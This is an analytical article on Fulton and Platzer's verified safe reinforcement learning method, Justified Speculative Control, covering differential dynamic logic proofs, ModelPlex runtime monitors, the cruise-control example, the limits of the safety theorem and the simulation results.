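# Fulton and Platzer's verified safe reinforcement learning with differential dynamic logic

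## The problem the paper addressed and the logic it uses

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, describes how a computer-checked safety proof can limit what a controller tries while it learns. The proof concerns a mathematical model of a physical system, such as a car in traffic. The controller tries only actions that the proof covers as long as the real system behaves like the model, but if the system departs from the model, the controller may try any action. Fulton and Platzer presented the method, called Justified Speculative Control (JSC), at AAAI, one of the main yearly conferences on artificial intelligence.

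The method is meant for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical motion: cars, trains, aircraft. Reinforcement learning is one way to get a controller for such a system without programming every decision. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many such steps it works out a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the aim of collecting the most reward over time. Q-learning, the simple variety that Fulton and Platzer used in their simulations, does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the algorithm moves that entry toward

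```
r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
```

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to supply equations for the agent's surroundings. But without them, the agent fills in its table of action values only by trying actions, so if it has never hit the car in front, no entry marks the collision as bad. It can safely learn this by crashing in a simulator, but not on a road. Fulton and Platzer add that testing alone cannot establish the safety of a system that operates in an open environment, such as a self-driving car.

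In formal verification, engineers write a model of the controller and the physics, then prove that no behaviour of the model is ever unsafe. If the model is wrong, for example because the real brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the proof guarantees nothing about the real system. Verified models also usually contain a nondeterministic controller, which permits several actions in a state without choosing among them. In the slides for their talk, Fulton and Platzer describe such a result as answering "what is safe" and not "what is useful". For example, a train that never releases its brakes satisfies any rule against overrunning a signal, but it isn't useful. Choosing a good action from the safe ones is an optimization problem, which reinforcement learning is suited to.

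### Hybrid programs

The models are hybrid programs, which mix discrete control choices with differential equations for motion. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds the language of these programs from six constructs. The 2018 paper includes a seventh, which assigns an arbitrary value to a variable.

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e, instantly |
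| `x := *` | Sets x to some arbitrary real number |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| `α; β` | Runs α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β, with no rule for which |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

The choice operator carries no probabilities and no preference, so a proof about `α ∪ β` has to hold whichever side runs. That suits the unpredictability of other drivers, and it suits decisions that the designer would rather leave open. Tests then cut the choices back. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a train controller that shows how:

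```
ctrl  ≡ (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

Here x is the train's position, v its speed and e the point it must not pass. The driver may always brake at rate B, but may accelerate at rate A only if the test succeeds. The test checks whether the train could accelerate for T seconds, the longest possible wait until the next decision, and then brake to a halt without passing e. If A = B = 1, T = 1 and the train is moving at 10 metres per second, stopping at once takes 50 metres, while accelerating for a second and then stopping takes 71. The driver must therefore brake with 60 metres left but may do either with 80, and the program does not specify which is better. The condition after the `&` sign, called the domain, uses the clock t to limit the wait between decisions to T seconds and keeps the brakes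 from pushing the train backwards.

### The safety formula and its proof

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is the logic in which one states and proves what is true after the runs of a hybrid program. For any program α, the formula `[α]P` means that P is true after every run of α, and `⟨α⟩P` means that P is true after at least one. The safety claims in the 2018 paper all have the shape

```
init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe
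```

This formula means that if the system starts in a state where init holds, then safe holds after any number of control cycles, whatever the choices. Because the differential equation may stop at any moment, "after every run" also covers the moments between decisions.

Fulton and Platzer's running example is a car on a straight line that can accelerate at rate A or coast:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p' = v, v' = a})*] v ≥ 0
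```

The formula states that a car that starts out moving forwards or standing still never goes backwards. There are infinitely many possible runs, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every control cycle and implies safety. For this car, the invariant can be v ≥ 0. Only the second requirement takes much work to prove. The proof rule for choice splits one cycle into an accelerating case and a coasting case. Solving the differential equations gives a speed of v + At in the first case and v in the second, and by arithmetic neither is negative when v, A and t are nonnegative.

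KeYmaera X is the theorem prover that checks such proofs. Its users and its own automation search for proofs with scripts called tactics, but only a small kernel can certify a result. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues put the kernel at about 1,700 lines of code when they introduced the tool in *KeYmaera X* (2015). In Platzer's interview with Creighton (2018), *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, the figure was 2,000. The predecessor, KeYmaera, had some 66,000 lines, all of which had to be right for a proof to count. The new prover as a whole is about as big as the old one, but people have to trust a much smaller part of it. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem, so developers can experiment more freely with automation.

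Users must also trust software outside those 2,000 lines, because KeYmaera X normally sends the leftover arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3. Platzer notes that the techniques for double-checking their answers work in practice only on problems of medium complexity. The logic itself needs less trust, because researchers have checked its soundness in two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

### Checking the model against the world

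A proof about a model does not by itself make a real car safer. Platzer illustrates this with a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and running the prover again would not make any actual car safer. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed ModelPlex to close this gap by turning a verified dL model into arithmetic checks that can run on a live system.

Mitsch and Platzer's check compares consecutive states, testing whether some run of the model could have led from the measurements before a step to those after it. Checking only the safety condition would catch a violation too late to prevent it, for example after a water tank has overflowed. Checking only the loop invariant has a similar flaw, because the proof covers the controller only while the invariant holds. In dL, the comparison of states is written as a `⟨α⟩` formula, and evaluating it directly would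 mean searching through choices and solving differential equations while the system waits. The theorem prover therefore reduces the formula to arithmetic in advance and proves the reduction correct, so the system only has to plug in numbers at runtime.

JSC uses two of these checks. The controller monitor tests whether an action is one that the verified controller permits in the current state. For the straight-line car, writing v⁺, p⁺ and a⁺ for the values after the decision, it is

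```
(v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ a⁺ = A) ∨ (v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ a⁺ = 0)
```

The controller may set the acceleration to A or to 0, but it may not directly change speed or position. With A = 2, requests for a = 3 and a = −1 both fail. Even gentle braking fails because the model puts no limit on how long an action lasts, so braking could eventually send the car backwards. The formula defines "safe" by the condition written after the box, and that condition forbids only going backwards.

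The model monitor tests whether the last observed change of state fits the model's controller and its equations of motion. With t for the time elapsed, it is

```
(t ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v + At ∧ p⁺ = p + vt + At²/2)
∨ (t ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p + vt)
```

Suppose A = 2 and the car is at p = 0 with v = 10. After one second of acceleration, the first line requires v⁺ = 12 and p⁺ = 10 + 1 = 11. If the speedometer reads 11, the first line fails, and the second fails too because the car wasn't coasting. Perhaps a hill or a headwind slowed the car. The failure means only that the car is no longer behaving like the model in the proof. Nothing bad has happened, since its speed is still not negative.

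Taken literally, those equalities would fail with any sensor noise, and Mitsch and Platzer say that a practical monitor needs some slack for the physics that the model neglects. False alarms can also occur when ModelPlex cannot reduce a formula to an exactly equivalent one, because it then uses a stricter condition that rejects some steps the model allows. Any step that passes is still a step of the model, so the safety proof applies to it.

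But that guarantee covers only what has already happened. A model monitor can't detect a deviation until it shows up in measurements, and by then the system may already be unsafe. ModelPlex therefore also offers a prediction monitor, which checks whether a disturbance of bounded size could cause harm before the next decision, but JSC does not use it.

### Funding, shielding and the claim to be first

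Part of the funding for this work came from the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which the institute describes as the first peer-reviewed programme of its kind, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Platzer's project, "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems", had a recommended grant of $200,000, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*. His group had already used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system, and the project aimed to reduce the considerable labour this had involved. The grant paid for much of the development of KeYmaera X, and Fulton and Platzer acknowledge it in the 2018 paper alongside two grants from the US National Science Foundation.

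Fulton and Platzer called JSC the "first approach toward provably safe Reinforcement Learning". As worded, the claim is incorrect. In August 2017 Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) posted *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which presents a method with a correctness proof covering both the learning phase and later use. It appeared at the same AAAI conference as Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper, which does not cite it. Fulton and Platzer also had a technical report out in 2017, so the two groups may have been working in parallel. But Alshiekh and colleagues cite earlier combinations of learning with formal guarantees. One of them, by Wen and colleagues, began with a nondeterministic strategy that was correct by construction and used reinforcement learning to narrow it down to an efficient one, which is close to what JSC does when its model is accurate. A year later, in *Verifiably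 Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) listed shielding beside JSC among the methods that give formal safety guarantees.

A narrower claim is better supported, and it depends on how the two methods get their guarantees. A shield is a component that stops a learning controller from taking actions not known to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs from a finite-state abstraction of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "next". In their example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm treats this as a game of 602 states against the environment and finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. The resulting shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than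 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could otherwise fill it.

Fulton and Platzer's models keep the differential equations, so they don't need to divide the physics into finitely many states. One proof covers every real-valued speed and position and every value of constants such as A and T, and a theorem prover has checked it step by step. None of the earlier work that Alshiekh and colleagues describe uses a machine-checked proof about continuous motion in a learning algorithm, so the claim to be "first" seems fair on this narrower point.

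Once the rule and the abstraction are in place, an algorithm produces the shield without human help, whereas in dL a person has to write the controller's tests and often find the invariant. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes no more than the abstraction makes necessary, but a safety proof in dL can hold even if the controller's tests are much stricter than they need to be.

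## The proof: how the algorithm works and what it guarantees

JSC adds two checks to an ordinary reinforcement learner. Fulton and Platzer describe the learner by two interchangeable functions: `choose` picks an action from a set, and `update` records what followed. In Q-learning, `choose` reads the table of action values and `update` revises it. Each control cycle begins with the model monitor (MM). If it passes, the learner may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor (CM) accepts, and if it fails, the learner may choose any action. The system then acts, observes the new state and updates the learner:

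```
previous := current := initial state
last := do nothing
until the episode ends:
    if MM(previous, last, current)
        u := choose from the actions a for which CM(a, current) holds
    else
        u := choose from all actions
    previous := current
    last := u
    current := the state observed after taking u
    update(previous, u, current)
```

The first check passes automatically because nothing has happened yet. The rule for choosing comes down to one condition. In state s, the learner may take action u if

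```
CM(u, s) ∨ ¬MM(previous state, previous action, s)
```

holds, which means that either the controller monitor accepts u or the model monitor has just failed. A failure frees only the next choice. The model monitor runs again one cycle later, and if it passes, the constraints return.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shields that overwrite an unsafe choice from shields that remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses. JSC is the second kind as long as the model monitor passes.

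The listing in the 2018 paper mistakenly omits the line `last := u`, so its variable for the last action, a0, starts as "do nothing" and never changes. If the algorithm were run as written, the check could fail whenever a car changed its acceleration, even if the model were perfect, and each failure would lift the constraints. Fulton and Platzer repeat the listing with the same omission in *Safe AI for CPS*, a review from later in 2018. The theorem is unaffected because it concerns a separate mathematical definition of the process, Definition 2 in the paper, which correctly uses the last action.

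### The cruise control model

The paper's main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front and must not hit it. The model tracks only the gap between the cars, rpos, the rate at which the gap changes, rvel, and the relative acceleration, racc. A negative rvel means that the gap is closing. (The paper defines rpos as an absolute value, which could never fall below zero, but the equations only make sense if rpos is a signed gap that becomes negative in a collision.) With the second test slightly rearranged, the model is

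```
ctrl  ≡ racc := A
      ∪ (?(rpos + rvel·T − BT²/2 ≥ (rvel − BT)²/(2A)); racc := −B)
      ∪ (?(rvel = 0); racc := 0)
plant ≡ {rpos' = rvel, rvel' = racc, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
```

The controller may always choose relative acceleration A, which opens the gap by slowing the follower relative to the leader. It may close the gap at rate B only if the long test succeeds, and it may keep the relative speed unchanged only if that speed is zero. T is the longest wait between decisions. The printed model never resets its clock c to zero, so the reader must assume a reset `c := 0` before each stretch of motion, as in the loops on Fulton and Platzer's slides.

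The long test, or guard, follows from a stopping distance. If the gap is closing and the follower begins to open it with relative acceleration A, the cars come another rvel²/(2A) closer before the approach ends. The follower can therefore avoid a collision if rpos ≥ rvel²/(2A). But a follower that chooses to close the gap may have to wait T seconds before it can switch. By then the relative velocity will be rvel − BT and the gap will be rpos + rvel·T − BT²/2, so the guard applies the stopping condition to those values.

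Suppose A = 4, B = 2 and T = 1, in metres and seconds, and the gap is closing at 6 metres per second (rvel = −6). From a gap of 20 metres, one more second of closing leaves 13 metres and a closing speed of 8. The follower then needs 64/8 = 8 metres to end the approach, so the controller may close. From 14 metres, another second of closing would leave only 7 of the 8 metres needed, so the controller may not close. It also may not hold its relative speed, because that speed isn't zero. It has to open the gap, which ends the approach with 9.5 metres left.

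The stopping condition rpos ≥ rvel²/(2A) is also the loop invariant. To see why, take the margin

```
m = rpos − rvel²/(2A)
```

which, for a closing gap, is the distance that would remain at the closest point if the follower began to open the gap now. Its rate of change is rvel·(1 − racc/A). When the follower opens the gap, racc = A and the margin stays the same. When it holds a relative speed of zero, the margin also stays the same. When it closes, the margin shrinks for as long as the cars are approaching, but the guard ensures that it is still nonnegative after T seconds. If the cars were moving apart at the start of the cycle, the margin first grows and then shrinks, so its lowest value is at one end of the cycle, and neither end is negative.

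So every cycle preserves the invariant. The model's initial condition includes the invariant, which implies safety because its squared term can't be negative. The safety condition rpos ≥ 0 would not work as an invariant by itself. A follower 1 metre behind the leader and closing at 8 metres per second satisfies it, but no permitted action can prevent a crash.

### The theorem

To state what JSC guarantees, Fulton and Platzer first define what it means for a model to be accurate. In their Definition 3, an environment E is accurately modelled if, for every state s and action u,

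```
(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl⟧  implies  (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦plant⟧
```

Here u(s) is the state immediately after the controller acts, E(s, u) is the state at the next decision, and the double brackets stand for all pairs of states that a program can connect. So whenever the verified controller permits an action, the motion that follows must be one the differential equations allow. The definition places no condition on forbidden actions, so the model can be quite wrong about their effects.

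Theorem 1 states that, given a valid safety formula, `init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe`, and the two monitors derived from it, every state that JSC reaches satisfies `safe` if the environment is accurately modelled. The claim would be false without the accuracy condition, which is missing from the printed list of assumptions but appears in the theorem's title and the sentence after it.

Fulton and Platzer give the full proof in a technical report and say in the paper only that it uses the loop invariant. The induction is short. In the initial state the invariant holds and the first model check passes, so the learner has to pick an action that the controller monitor accepts. That action is a run of ctrl, and since the model is accurate, the motion that follows is a run of plant. Together they make up one cycle of the verified model, so the invariant holds in the new state too. The model monitor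 also passes, because the transition fits the model, and the learner again has only verified actions to choose from. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the clause that permits unverified actions never takes effect. Since the invariant implies safe, every state along the way is safe.

This argument holds however the learner chooses its actions, so it applies to Q-learning, to A3C (a method that trains neural networks) and even to a learner that picks at random. It also applies during training, from the first action, when the learner knows nothing. But the theorem guarantees only safety, so a follower that always widens the gap satisfies it.

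Engineers may want to extract the learned policy and run it without further learning. Fulton and Platzer extend the guarantee to this case if a fallback policy already known to be safe is supplied. The fallback is probably needed because training rarely visits every state, and in an unvisited state the table gives no basis for preferring a permitted action. For cruise control, the fallback could be to widen the gap to the car ahead. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) advises keeping the monitors running after deployment, even if they guided the training, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

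### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state directly. Suppose the distance sensor always reads 2 metres too far. At a true gap of 14 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the sensor reads 16. The guard calculates that closing would leave 9 metres, more than the 8 required, and permits it, but the gap actually left is 7. The model monitor will not detect the error, because it checks how the gap changes and a constant offset cancels out. Platzer acknowledges that the guarantees for control depend on bounded sensing errors, and he regards finding well-supported bounds as the true challenge.

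The controller must also have a permitted action in every state it reaches. In cruise control, it can always widen the gap to the car ahead. If a model reaches a state where no action is permitted, the formal definition ends the sequence of states there. The theorem covers only the states up to that point, although a real car would keep moving. Fulton and Platzer remark that such models are often broken.

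The induction also requires the model monitor to pass every step that the model allows, but ModelPlex guarantees the converse, that the model allows every step that passes. For instance, Mitsch and Platzer evaluate their formulas with interval arithmetic, which prevents rounding errors from producing a false pass but makes the monitors stricter. This is harmless in their design, because a failed check triggers a verified fail-safe action. In JSC, a false alarm removes the constraints, so a rounding error could free the learner to take an unsafe action even in a world that matches the model exactly. The 2018 paper mentions false alarms but not this consequence.

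JSC detects a departure from the model only after it happens. For example, the follower that was 20 metres behind was allowed to close for another second. The model predicts a gap of 13 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, but during that second another car cuts in at the leader's speed, leaving a gap of 7 metres. The model monitor's check fails, but the follower has already taken the action that brought it this close. It needs 8 metres to stop closing the gap, so even its best response leads to a crash.

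Passing a later check does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the follower in this example brakes at once. A second later it is 1 metre behind and closing at 4 metres per second. That change fits the equations, so the model monitor passes and the constraints return. But the follower needs 2 metres to stop closing in, so the only action the controller monitor accepts, continued braking, ends in a collision.

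Fulton and Platzer do not discuss this case, so this is an inference from their definitions. The model monitor tests the latest change of state, but the proof also requires the invariant to hold before that change. Here the invariant failed when the other car cut in. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about controller monitors explicitly assumes that the current state satisfies the invariant, which they establish through an unbroken series of passed model checks from a valid initial state.

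JSC does not check the invariant itself, and adding this as a third check would help. In the cruise control model, the invariant is also the initial condition, so any state that satisfies it can serve as a new initial state, and the theorem applies again if the world fits the model from then on.

### Whether to drop the constraints

The theorem does not cover what the learner does after the model monitor fails. JSC then drops every constraint, which may be worse than keeping the old ones. Suppose the other car cuts in 9 metres ahead instead of 7, with the closing speed again at 8 metres per second. The old constraints would force the follower to open the gap, and it would end the approach with 1 metre to spare. JSC lets it close the gap instead, and if it does, the cars touch after one second. An inexperienced learner might well do this, because the constraints kept it from ever closing in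 such a state while the model held, and its table therefore contains no evidence that closing is bad.

Fulton and Platzer argue for speculation on the grounds that the old constraints are no longer justified when the model fails. Their slides contrast the safe outcome that the model predicts with a real outcome that is a crash, and they conclude, "Unsafe speculation is justified when model deviates from reality". This is a good argument if the change in the physics lasts for some time. When a fault makes the command to open the gap useless, a controller restricted to that command will hit the leader, but an unverified action, such as changing lanes, might avoid the collision.

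The argument is weaker for a single surprise. After a car cuts in, the equations of motion are as accurate as before, and the old constraints are probably still the best guide available. A failed check does not distinguish between the two situations, and JSC treats them alike. It seems safer to keep the constraints after one failure if the invariant still holds, and to release them only if the failures continue. Fulton and Platzer's own refinement rewards the learner for returning to states that the model explains, but it doesn't forbid any actions.

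Fulton and Platzer were more cautious in the later review. They called JSC's behaviour outside the model a "best-effort attempt" and said that a system should switch to an unverified model only as a last resort. In a footnote, they added that safety guarantees are obviously lost unless the deviations from the model are bounded. In 2019, when they introduced a method for learning with several candidate models, they included JSC among the approaches that give no formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail.

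If engineers know a bound on the disturbance, they can include it in the model before proving anything. The review's example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle, with a disturbance of at most dmax added to its acceleration. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the brakes slow the car at only B − dmax instead of B. At 10 metres per second with B = 5, the car needs 10 metres to stop without a disturbance and 12.5 metres if dmax = 1. The proof covers every disturbance within the bound, however rare. Fulton and Platzer see no safe way to ignore a disturbance with a 5% probability, because it might still occur during a long drive. A larger bound protects against more disturbances but makes the car keep a greater distance. The method also requires dmax to stay below B, since otherwise the brakes might not slow the car at all.

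## The paper's simulations with accurate and inaccurate models

Fulton and Platzer used simulations of the cruise control task to explore how well the learned controller drives and what it does when the model is wrong, neither of which the theorem covers. They called the results "preliminary but promising".

### The simulated task

Fulton and Platzer built the task in OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing reinforcement learners. The follower has the verified model's three actions. To keep the Q-learning table finite, they divided the possible gaps and relative speeds into a grid. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which may take any action, with Q-learning under JSC.

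Each learner trained for 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps. Fulton and Platzer then extracted the policy and ran it from every starting state on the grid, except those where even the hardest braking could not prevent a crash. The outcomes for each policy add up to 12,848 starts, and the paper mentions 20,000 possible initial states, so the rest are presumably the ones they excluded. They counted a run as a crash if the follower hit the leader, as falling behind if the follower braked so often that it lost track of the leader, and as steady otherwise.

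### Results with an accurate model

In the first set of runs, the simulated cars moved exactly as the model predicts.

| Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: fall behind | JSC: steady | Plain: crash | Plain: fall behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

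The policies learned under JSC never crashed, and Fulton and Platzer report that JSC entered no unsafe states during training either. Plain Q-learning crashed from more than 80% of starts. JSC's results agree with the theorem, but they aren't evidence of learning, because a follower that always opened the gap would also have avoided every crash and unsafe state without training.

The other columns better measure what the learner achieved, and the results are unimpressive. JSC fell behind from 96–98% of starts and was steady from at most 3.7%. According to the paper's text, JSC meets "significantly fewer fall-behind states" than plain Q-learning, but the table shows far more: 12,559 against 2,162 after 1,000 steps. The claim may refer to states met during training, for which the paper gives no counts, or it may be a mistake.

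Fulton and Platzer conclude that learning with JSC is more efficient. JSC had between three and seven times as many steady runs as plain Q-learning, which offers some support, but most of that advantage could come from not crashing. Among the runs that did not crash, plain Q-learning was steady in 1.9%, 4.0% and 3.1% at the three training lengths, and JSC in 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.7%. This comparison is imperfect, because the starts that plain Q-learning survived may have been easier. Still, it gives little reason to think that JSC made the learner better at following. JSC does find safe policies sooner, as the paper's introduction says, but only because every policy it permits is safe when the model is accurate.

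An overly conservative model is probably not the main reason good driving was so rare. Feng and colleagues point out that a shield built on a conservative model may force a system to be overly cautious, but the cruise control constraints leave plenty of room. With the values used earlier (A = 4, B = 2, T = 1), they let a follower moving at the leader's speed close the gap whenever it is at least 1.5 metres behind.

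A likelier cause is too little training. With 20,000 states and three actions, the table would have 60,000 entries. If a training step is one control decision, 1,000 steps could reach at most one entry in sixty, and 100,000 steps would visit each entry fewer than twice on average. The paper calls the steps "simulations" in one place, which would mean more training experience. Plain Q-learning also crashed about as often after 100,000 steps as after 1,000, so it had hardly learned the task and was a weak baseline.

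The reward may also have contributed. Fulton and Platzer do not specify it in the paper, but the slides for their talk label the goal of ordinary JSC "Don't hit the leader". If the reward penalised only collisions, it gave the learner no incentive to keep up. Fulton and Platzer also do not report how many starts allowed steady following, so 3.7% may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

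### Results when the gap sometimes jumped

To make the model wrong, Fulton and Platzer had the simulator shift the cars' relative position by −2 units with a probability of 5%. Each shift put the follower 2 units closer to the leader than the equations predicted.

| Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: fall behind | JSC: steady | Plain: crash | Plain: fall behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
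| 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

JSC crashed from fewer than ten starts each time, while plain Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of JSC's crashes to the faults they injected. The gap was almost as large before they added the disturbance, so we can learn little from it about how JSC copes with a wrong model.

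JSC crashed rarely in large part because it usually fell behind. A jump of 2 units reduces the margin m from the invariant proof by 2. If m was at least 2 before the jump, the loop invariant still holds afterwards and the follower can still avoid a collision. A follower that keeps dropping back soon has a much larger margin than that, and JSC again fell behind from more than 96% of starts. A policy that followed closely would have been a harder test.

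The disturbance was also mild. If the 5% applies to each step, the equations are exactly right in nineteen steps out of twenty, and they are right again immediately after a jump. Fulton and Platzer chose relative coordinates partly because they make the system more likely to return to a modelled state after a disturbance. The old constraints therefore remained useful almost throughout. A lasting fault, such as brakes that lose half their strength for the rest of the journey, would be a more demanding test and a better reason to drop the constraints. When Fulton and Platzer tried a lasting error in acceleration in 2019, JSC crashed more often than their newer method.

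The experiment would have been more informative if it had compared JSC with a controller that keeps the verified constraints even after the model monitor fails. Such a controller would also have avoided most crashes here, and perhaps more than JSC did. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether speculation helped, did nothing or caused some of the crashes.

### Rewarding a return to the model

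The last experiment tested a variant called JSCQ, which changes the learner's goal once the model monitor has failed. The ordinary monitor gives only a yes or no. In the earlier example of the follower 20 metres behind, the model predicts a gap of 13 metres after another second of closing. The monitor fails in the same way whether the measured gap is 11 metres or 12.9.

JSCQ replaces the yes-or-no result with a distance, which in this example could be 2 metres in one case and 0.1 in the other. The monitor is already suited to this because it consists largely of equations between predicted and measured values, as Fulton and Platzer show in slides for another talk. The size of the mismatch can then serve as a reward signal. In their later review, they describe this as rewarding the system for minimising the error between the model's predictions and the sensor readings.

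They compared the two versions at three disturbance rates and counted the starts that led to a crash:

| Perturbation | JSC | JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer read this as a tie for small perturbations and an advantage for JSCQ as they grow. The differences are too small to support that. If crashes were independent events, a difference of up to about 9 would be unremarkable for counts of this size, and 41 and 34 differ by only 7. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the runs in one cell seem to share a single learned policy, and retraining could produce a different one. The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars. In the previous experiment, JSC's crashes went from 3 to 7 to 5 as training lengthened, a wider spread than the gap between JSC and JSCQ at 5% or 25%.

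In the most important cell, JSCQ at 50%, Fulton and Platzer's slides give 24 crashes instead of the paper's 34. Every other number is the same, and one of these two is presumably a typo. The strength of the result depends partly on which is right, because a fall from 41 to 24 would be harder to attribute to chance than a fall from 41 to 34.

It's also unclear how the new reward could have helped in this task. The simulator shifts the gap at random, whatever the follower does, so if the distance measured only errors in the predicted motion, the learner could do nothing to reduce it. But the model monitor also checks whether the verified controller permits the chosen action. If the distance included that check, JSCQ would penalise forbidden actions and push the learner back towards the old constraints. That could prevent some crashes, but it would be an argument for keeping the constraints,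 at least in this task. The paper does not give the formula for the distance, so this is a guess.

A fairer test of JSCQ would use a disturbance that the follower can escape, such as an icy stretch of road, so that returning to the model would mean getting off the ice. Measuring how long the return takes would also help. According to the review, the reward drove the agent back to known safe states quickly, but the published table counts only crashes.

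Qian and Mitsch developed the idea further in work funded by the US Federal Railroad Administration. They generate the safety-related parts of a reward function from verified hybrid systems models. They interpret a monitor quantitatively, measuring how robustly an action stays within the safe limits, so they can also distinguish a comfortably safe action from a barely safe one, whereas JSCQ uses its distance only after the model has failed.

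### What a simulation adds to the theorem

A simulation can reveal mistakes in translating mathematics into code. For instance, there were no crashes with an accurate model, which suggests that the simulated version of JSC did not share the printed listing's mistake about the last action. For their 2019 simulations, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C output into Python and replaced the continuous models with a conservative discretisation. The safety proof covers neither step. They note that a verified compilation process can remove both sources of doubt, but used the Python prototype for convenience.

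With an accurate model, the simulator is deterministic and the extracted policy always picks the same action in the same state, so one run from each start on the grid is a complete check of those starts. But the check covers only that grid and one choice of constants, while the theorem covers every real-valued gap and speed. With random jumps, one run from each start is only a sample, and a second run might crash from different starts.

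Sampling also becomes impractical for larger tasks. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) argues that certifying a self-driving car by statistics alone would take an unrealistic amount of evidence, and that even a slight modification would require certifying it again from the beginning. Similarly, if Fulton and Platzer changed the reward so that the follower kept up with the leader, they would have to rerun all 12,848 starts to find out how it drives. They would not need a new proof that it avoids collisions, as long as the model was accurate.

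## Later studies: several models, camera images and neural networks

### Several candidate models

The 2018 theorem requires a single model that is accurate from the start. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer replaced that model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof and pair of monitors. The learner may take an action only if the controller monitor of every remaining candidate accepts it. After each step, the algorithm discards any candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed result. Each discard can remove constraints, so the learner can choose from more actions as it learns how its environment behaves.

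In the cruise control example with A = 4, B = 2 and T = 1, suppose the follower is 16 metres behind the leader and closing at 6 metres per second, but its commands may be taking effect at only half strength. If they work fully, closing for another second leaves 9 metres, and the follower needs 8 to end the approach. At half strength, closing leaves 9.5 metres, but the follower needs 12.25. Closing is therefore unsafe under the half-strength model, so the follower has to open the gap. After a second of that, the full-strength model predicts a gap of 12 metres and the half-strength model predicts 11, so the next measurement rules one of them out. JSC with only the full-strength model would have let the follower close, and if the commands were really at half strength, a crash would then have been unavoidable.

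The safety proof is the same induction as before. An accurate candidate passes every model check, so it stays in the set, and the learner takes only actions that this candidate permits. The other candidates can only restrict the allowed actions further. The proof does not require knowing in advance which candidate is accurate.

Fulton and Platzer generate candidates by editing a verified model and its proof script together. For example, one of their updates adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, adjusts the controller's tests and repairs the proof to match. They also describe a learner that prefers actions which tell the candidates apart. For the follower above, holding the relative speed constant would not do this, because half of zero is zero. They prove that such a learner almost surely ends up with just the accurate model, provided every state offers a safe action that would rule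 out each wrong candidate.

In their cruise control test, the simulator multiplied the commanded acceleration by an unknown factor, which it redrew for each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method never crashed, while JSC crashed 204 times, about once every five episodes. The new method also collected more reward. These figures aren't comparable with the 2018 tables, where the disturbance was an occasional jump in position. The test also suited the new method, since Fulton and Platzer designed it around a candidate set that contains the true model. Still, it tests JSC better than the 2018 experiments did, because the error persisted throughout each episode.

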